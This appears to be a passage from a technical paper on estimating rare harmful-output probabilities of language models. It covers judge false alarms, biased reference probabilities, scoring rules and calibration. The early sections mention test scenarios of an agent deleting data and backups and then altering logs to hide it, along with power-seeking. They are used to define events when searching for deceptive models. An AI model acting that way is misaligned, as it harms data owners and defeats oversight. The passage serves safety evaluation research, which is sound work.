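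People still have to decide beforehand which files are important and which deletions the user has authorised. If someone asks the agent to free up disk space and it removes an old backup, the record shows the deletion but not whether it was a mistake. They also have to decide whether it counts if the agent deletes a file and then restores it. If the agent lacks the necessary permission, a destructive command leaves all the files in place, although the same command would have succeeded on a machine with looser settings. If the outcome depends on network delays or other programs, the same commands may delete the data in one run and fail in the next, so the definition of the event must include the state of the environment as well as the agent's output.

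Many harms leave no such record. Yang and colleagues also mention leaking sensitive data, irreversible financial transactions and power-seeking. A log can show that data left the system or that a payment went through, but not always whether it should have. No single log entry corresponds to power-seeking. When a model explains how to make a poison, the consequence depends on what the reader does next, which no one can observe in a test environment.

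When researchers use a very wide range of inputs to look for a deceptive model, some of those inputs would lead even an honest agent to delete important data by accident, perhaps because a file path was garbled or the user confused two disks. If such accidents happen once in a million runs and deliberate sabotage once in a hundred million, researchers can learn almost nothing about sabotage by counting deletions.

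Wu and Hilton require a catastrophe that no model could trigger by accident because people can disagree about what counts as the event. For the agent, the event might be deleting the data, destroying the backups and then altering the log to conceal both. That definition leaves few borderline cases, but it excludes accidental deletions, which may harm the data's owner just as much. It is therefore better for finding hidden intentions than for forecasting losses.

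### When the definition changes after sampling

Definitions also change because people learn of new harms or revise their policies. The toxicity experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how well existing samples can be reused after such a change. They set up each method for a threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold and recounted the same samples instead of generating new ones.

Two of the methods, Angell and colleagues' method and Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, draw from a proposal. Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo learns to score partial texts and steers the writing towards the event. The third, Weighted Ensemble, copies promising partial texts but always continues them with the original model. The percentages show how far the average of 40 runs is from the reference, and the last column gives the range for four versions of Weighted Ensemble.

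| Threshold | Reference probability | Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5% | 3.2% | 0.6% to 14.4% |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% to 5.5% |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.3% | 36.1% | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.9% | 58.1% | 1.2% to 14.1% |

The proposals fail because they are specialised for the original event. An ideal proposal for that event produces only stories that score at least 5, so reweighting its outputs can't recover the stories that score 4. Real proposals are less extreme, and these two produced some of the milder stories. But their estimates at the lowest threshold included only about 27% and 31% of the probability that the new definition added.

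Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the resulting error. Let ρ be the share of the enlarged event that is new, η the share of the proposal's draws that land in the new part, and N the number of draws. The relative standard error is then at least

√((ρ²/η − 1)/N).

Here ρ is 0.85 and N is 4,096. The error would be at least 42% if one draw in 1,000 landed in the new part, and at least 420% if one in 100,000 did. Even 40 runs may contain too few of the rare, heavily weighted draws that would correct the average.

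Weighted Ensemble avoids this problem because its weights always describe the original model's distribution, even though the old definition influenced which partial texts the program copied. Recounting the stored stories therefore gives an unbiased estimate of any new event's probability, but the estimate may vary a lot between runs if the new event includes kinds of text that the program rarely copied.

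The small errors in the last column matter less than the large ones beside them because the reference values are themselves uncertain. They come from about a million ordinary samples, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15% at the original threshold of 5 and 6% at the lowest threshold of 3. Errors of 1% and 14% are therefore hard to tell apart at the original threshold, but errors of about 60% at the lowest are far too large to be explained by chance variation in the reference. Ordinary samples can also be reused when the definition changes. The same number of them, 40 runs of 14,336, would contain about 166 stories that score at least 3, enough to estimate that probability to within about 8%. The experiment shows that Weighted Ensemble's samples remain valid, but not that they give better estimates than simple counting for the wider event.

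Narrowing a definition is much safer than widening it, because a proposal that covers the wider event also covers every part of it. When people disagree, researchers can build the proposal for the outer rule and keep all the outputs. In the earlier example, an ideal proposal for the outer event would produce a clear failure about once in a hundred draws. Ten thousand draws would therefore yield about 100 clear failures, enough to estimate the inner probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 10%. Naive sampling would need a billion draws for the same precision.

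## When does a faulty event definition make the wrong estimator look best?

Researchers rank estimation methods by how close their estimates come to a reference probability. Suppose the same fixed judge labels every method's outputs and the ordinary samples used to compute the reference. Over many runs, an unbiased method's estimates average out to the probability of the judged event, including false alarms. The reference measures that same probability, so the judge's mistakes affect both equally.

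In their comparison, Angell and colleagues use the same judge to decide which replies from the original and altered models count. If the estimates from the two models agree, the altered model probably produces the kinds of reply that the judge flags. Agreement isn't evidence that the judge is right, and the researchers list fallible judges among their study's limitations.

However, a benchmark often scores only one run per event, and that run's result depends on which part of the event its proposal reaches.

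### When methods find different parts of the event

Suppose a model produces real harm with probability 10⁻⁶. The judge flags every harmful output, but it also flags harmless outputs with a total probability of 10⁻⁴. The judged event therefore has a probability of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. A reference estimate based on 100 million ordinary outputs would include about 10,100 flags, so its relative error for the judged event would be only about 1%.

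Suppose one method uses a "harm proposal", which produces real harm in half its draws but a false alarm in only one in a million. Nearly every run of 1,000 draws contains about 500 harmful outputs and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶. About one run in 1,000 includes a false alarm, which has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 0.1. The average over all runs is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, so the method is unbiased for the judged event.

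Another method uses a "false-alarm proposal", which produces false alarms in half its draws and leaves real harm at its original probability.

| Proposal | Typical estimate | Against the reference | Against the probability of real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm proposal | 10⁻⁶ | 101 times too low | correct |
| False-alarm proposal | 10⁻⁴ | 1% too low | 100 times too high |

On the benchmark, the harm proposal's estimate would appear to be off by two orders of magnitude and the false-alarm proposal's almost exactly right. Anyone who followed this ranking would choose a method that almost never finds a harmful output.

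A real judge could make the wrong estimator look best if it wrongly flagged some refusals, perhaps because they describe the request in detail. A proposal that makes refusals less likely would rarely produce those responses, so it would miss the false alarms. If the false alarms were mostly vague half-answers instead, the same proposal would produce more of them along with more real harm, and the comparison would be fairer.

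The penalty depends on the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. If a method finds all the flagged harm and none of the false alarms, its estimate equals the reference multiplied by the precision. At a precision of 90%, the estimate is 10% too low, which hardly matters. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, only 22% of the flagged replies were harmful, so such a method's estimate would be 4.6 times too low. An error that large could easily change which of two good methods ranks higher.

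### Tuning a proposal on the judge's hits

Tuning can also shift a proposal away from real harm and toward false alarms. Angell and colleagues tune theirs on the replies that the judge flagged, so with enough samples each part of the judged event influences the choice of proposal in proportion to its probability. In the invented example, 99% of that influence would come from false alarms.

This is the right way to tune a proposal for the judged event, but it undermines the easiest way to correct the judge, which is to have people check the flagged outputs. With the harm proposal, people would confirm about 500 outputs in a run and recover the correct probability of 10⁻⁶. In 99.9% of runs with the false-alarm proposal, they would reject every flagged output, and the corrected estimate would be zero.

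A proposal can drift further when the tuning can change more. Angell and colleagues adjust only three settings when they estimate harmful replies, and they use the same settings for every request, which leaves little room to exploit the judge's peculiarities. Retraining the model's weights to raise a judge's score would leave much more. Yang and colleagues do retrain weights, but their signals come from known tokens or a simple word-based classifier, so their experiments don't test this danger.

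### References that rest on a few hits

Even with a perfect judge, a reference probability is uncertain if it is based on only a few hits. Parulekar and Liu estimate that Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities have a relative error of about 48% at 10⁻⁹ (about four hits in 2³² samples), 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷.

For the rarest targets, noise in the references has a standard deviation of up to 0.19 orders of magnitude. The errors of the two methods that were run repeatedly have standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across targets. Noise in the references can therefore change the ranking of methods with similar errors on this benchmark, but it can't explain a large gap between them.

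Choosing events by their references causes a different problem, because the errors tend to go in one direction. Wu and Hilton drew their targets from tokens with a reference of at least 10⁻⁹, which takes at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of getting that many and entering the benchmark with a reference at least 2.3 times too high. Tokens of the same probability that get fewer hits are excluded, so their lower references can't offset the error.

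The effect can be much larger in Angell and colleagues' comparison. With 10,000 ordinary replies per request, the smallest reference above zero is 10⁻⁴, and the comparison excludes requests whose reference is zero. A request with a true probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ has an 18% chance of producing at least one hit and staying in the comparison. If it stays in, its reference is at least five times too high, so a correct estimate looks at least five times too low, and an estimate that is five times too high can match the reference exactly.

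For any true probability, the surviving references are too high on average by a factor of one over the share of requests that survive.

| True probability | Share of requests kept | Average surviving reference ÷ true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99.995% | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 1.6 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 5.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% | 100 |

The comparison excludes the most requests for the safest models. For Olmo-3-7B, it can cover only about 56 of the 313 requests, because the judge flagged none of the model's ordinary replies to the rest.

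Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference probabilities are noisy for rare events. For a reference of 10⁻³, based on ten hits, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (The paper prints the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, evidently a typo.) Excluding the zeros adds a bias that this interval does not account for.

They also raise any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that value. If the reference probability is 10⁻⁴, an estimate of zero therefore counts as two orders of magnitude too low. With a floor of 10⁻⁸, it would count as four orders of magnitude too low. Naive sampling with 500 draws returns zero 95% of the time when the probability is 10⁻⁴, so its measured error would depend mainly on where the researchers set the floor.

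Some of the estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary replies. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². That may be right, or it may be too low because the proposal missed most of the replies that the judge would flag.

### Four ways to score an estimate

Researchers also have to decide how bad each error is. Let p be the reference, p̂ the estimate and r = p̂/p their ratio, so that a perfect estimate has r = 1. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

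1/r + ln r − 1,

which penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. Squared log error, (log₁₀ r)², treats them alike. Both are infinite if the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to stay finite at zero and to let researchers choose how much worse an underestimate should be. For one event, the loss is

p^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where the integral runs from p to p̂. A larger α penalises underestimates more. Raising γ above zero gives rarer events extra weight, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the loss finite. If γ and ε are both zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 gives

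2√r + 2/√r − 4,

which is the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low.

The table compares these losses with relative squared error, (r − 1)², a common measure in statistics. The columns have different scales, so only the differences within a column matter.

| Estimate ÷ reference | Itakura–Saito | Squared log error | Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | Relative squared error |
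|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 4 | 16.2 | 9,801 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.0 | 81 |
| 1/10 | 6.7 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 94.4 | 4 | 16.2 | 0.98 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | finite | 1 |

Relative squared error can be misleading for rare events because it never exceeds 1 for an underestimate, however far off. For an event of probability 10⁻⁹, naive sampling with 128 draws has an expected relative squared error of about 7.8 million, since a single hit gives an enormous overestimate. An estimator that always returned zero would score 1 and appear to be 7.8 million times better. Yang and colleagues found a milder case with the token "TheNitrome", which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Of the tokens they plotted, it had the worst estimates, mostly far too low, but the largest improvement over naive sampling in relative squared error.

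They use quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀ r| over repeated runs on the same event, with estimates of zero counted as infinite error. A value of 1 means 95% of runs come within a factor of ten of the reference. Naive sampling reaches that value with about three expected hits, because the chance of seeing none then falls to 5%.

Quantile log error ignores the worst 5% of runs. A proposal can miss half of the event and still easily meet the factor-of-ten standard. If an agent has two equally likely ways to delete data and the proposal covers only one, nearly every run gives half the true probability, for a quantile log error of only 0.3.

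The Shifted-Power Bregman loss penalizes an estimate of zero roughly as much as an estimate equal to ε, which Parulekar and Liu set to 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for α = 1.5. A zero therefore counts as about 290 times too low when the target probability is 10⁻⁹, and nearly three million times too low when it is 10⁻⁵. So ε serves much the same purpose as Angell and colleagues' floor, but Parulekar and Liu tested how much their choice mattered by varying ε over four orders of magnitude. The losses of Wu and Hilton's two search methods, which often return zero, changed steeply as ε varied.

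The rules also lead to different estimates when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, gives the right expected number of failures, and it also minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Statisticians call a rule proper if the average minimises its expected loss. The estimate that minimises expected squared log error is 10⁻⁷, which understates the expected number of failures about fivefold.

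Only the integral in Parulekar and Liu's loss is proper, although they list being proper among the loss's advantages. They multiply the integral by a power of p so that rare and common events count about equally, and with α = 1.5 that factor moves the best answer back to 10⁻⁷. An exactly correct estimate still has the lowest loss, so this matters only when the true probability is uncertain, as it usually is for rare events.

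### A ranking that reverses

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu showed that the choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two methods. They compared Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which recombines parts of observed activations, with their own splitting method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations. At each level, it keeps roughly the best 40% and moves copies of those in 900 small steps, using a gradient to pull the samples back towards typical activations. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

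The events are Wu and Hilton's single tokens, so no judge is involved. The table shows the average loss over all eight input recipes, with γ = 0.

| Model | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

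With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS wins on two models and nearly ties on the third. Changing α to 2 leaves the estimates unchanged, but GA-AMLS then loses on all three models by a factor of at least five.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, which adds little to the loss at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the references overall, but some of its estimates are far too low. If one estimate among 256 targets is 100,000 times too low, it adds about 390 to the average loss at α = 2 but only 2.5 at α = 1.5 (ignoring ε). A few such failures can therefore determine the ranking at α = 2.

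Many of the failures involve hexadecimal inputs. On the two-layer model with α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had a lower loss on six of the eight recipes, but its loss of 273 on hexadecimal strings raised its average to a near tie. The likely cause is the distribution that GA-AMLS fits to the activations. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets, one estimate was at least a thousand times too low with the standard settings, compared with 11 estimates with a normal distribution, which makes extreme activations much rarer. Repeating a run doesn't help much, because repeated estimates for the same target barely differ.

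Noisy references affect how to read the result for α = 1.5, though they don't explain the reversal. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without targets that had fewer than 20 or 50 reference hits, GA-AMLS no longer won consistently. GA-AMLS does better on rare targets. On the two-layer model, its loss was 18.5 against 108.0 for targets with 5 to 19 reference hits, but 89.2 against 14.9 for those with at least 2,000. It still won on all three models for targets with 50 to 199 hits, whose references are accurate to about 14%. The overall ranking therefore also depends on how many rare targets the benchmark includes.

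Parulekar and Liu conclude that the method that overestimates may be preferable for a cautious audit, and suggest an α between 3 and 6 for catastrophic risks. That is reasonable if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But such a rule also favors inflating estimates. If a method's estimates are equally often 100 times too high and 100 times too low, multiplying them all by 50 would cut its average Itakura–Saito loss from 49 to 3.9 without adding any information about which events are likely.

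This makes a faulty judge more damaging, because a rule meant to prevent false reassurance can favour a greatly inflated estimate over the correct one. In the invented example, the correct estimate of real harm, 10⁻⁶, has an Itakura–Saito loss of 95 against the judged reference. An estimate of 10⁻², which is 10,000 times too high, has a loss of only 3.6.

### Calibrating on answers one would not have

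Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with

a·xᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c separately for each combination of method, model and input recipe to make the Itakura–Saito loss as small as possible. To limit overfitting, they left out each target in turn and fitted the numbers to the rest. A positive b turns a zero into a usable estimate, and a corrects a method that is consistently too high or too low.

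Parulekar and Liu object that this requires known reference probabilities for other rare events, which nobody would have in practice. Their own loss also uses reference probabilities, including to set ε and the weights, but it only scores estimates and doesn't change them.

The objection holds if the score is meant to show how accurate a method would be in use. Calibrated scores can still show whether a method distinguishes more likely events from rarer ones. One could also fit a, b and c to common events, which naive sampling can measure, and apply them to rare ones. But Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates the rarest targets most, so a correction fitted to common ones would probably be too small.

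When a judge defines the event, calibration can also hide the judge's false alarms. If false alarms were 100 times as likely as real harm for every event in a benchmark, setting a to 101 would make the harm proposal's estimates match the references perfectly, even though the adjusted estimates would be 101 times the probability of real harm.

### Checks that expose these faults

A proposal's own draws can't show what it has missed, but flagged outputs from ordinary sampling can, because they represent the judged event in its true proportions. Researchers can calculate the importance weight each flagged output would have under the proposal by running both models over the text once. In the invented example, about 99% of these outputs would have a weight of 100 under the harm proposal, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the harmful outputs it usually draws. Ten flagged outputs would be enough to show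 that the proposal had missed most of the judged event.

This check doesn't show whether the missing part is harmful, so people have to read some of the flagged outputs. Reading all 10,100 behind the invented reference would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each and would confirm about 100 harmful outputs, enough for a new reference of 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%. Against that reference, the harm proposal's estimate would be right, while the false-alarm proposal would usually have no confirmed hits.

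Adding a second judge takes less work. Suppose it flags all the real harm but only a tenth of the first judge's false alarms. Counting only outputs that both judges flag lowers the reference to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the harm proposal's estimate goes from 101 times too low to 11 times too low. A shift that large suggests that the first judge's errors determine the ranking. If nothing changes, the judges may be making the same mistakes.

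Researchers can avoid the bias from excluded zeros by keeping every request and comparing totals. A hundred requests with a true probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would produce about 20 hits in a million ordinary replies, enough to estimate their combined probability to within about 22%. If researchers need to select requests, they can use half of the replies to choose them and the other half, including zeros, as the reference.

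Researchers can choose the scoring rule before they see the estimates, so that it doesn't determine the result unnoticed. They can also report how many estimates were zero and how many were more than ten times too high or too low. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, readers could see from those counts that one method tends to overestimate and the other occasionally fails badly, which a single average hides.

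Researchers can test for the judge problem deliberately by using token events with nearly exact references. They could pick one token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ to stand for real harm and another with a probability of 10⁻⁴ to stand for false alarms, and define the event as either token appearing. Yang and colleagues' way of computing references extends to this event if researchers add the two tokens' probabilities at each position for as long as neither has appeared. Because each token's probability is also known separately, an estimate near 10⁻⁶ would show that the estimator had missed the false-alarm token. An estimate near 10⁻⁴ could come from an estimator that never found the harm token, so researchers would also need to count how often each token appeared among the hits.
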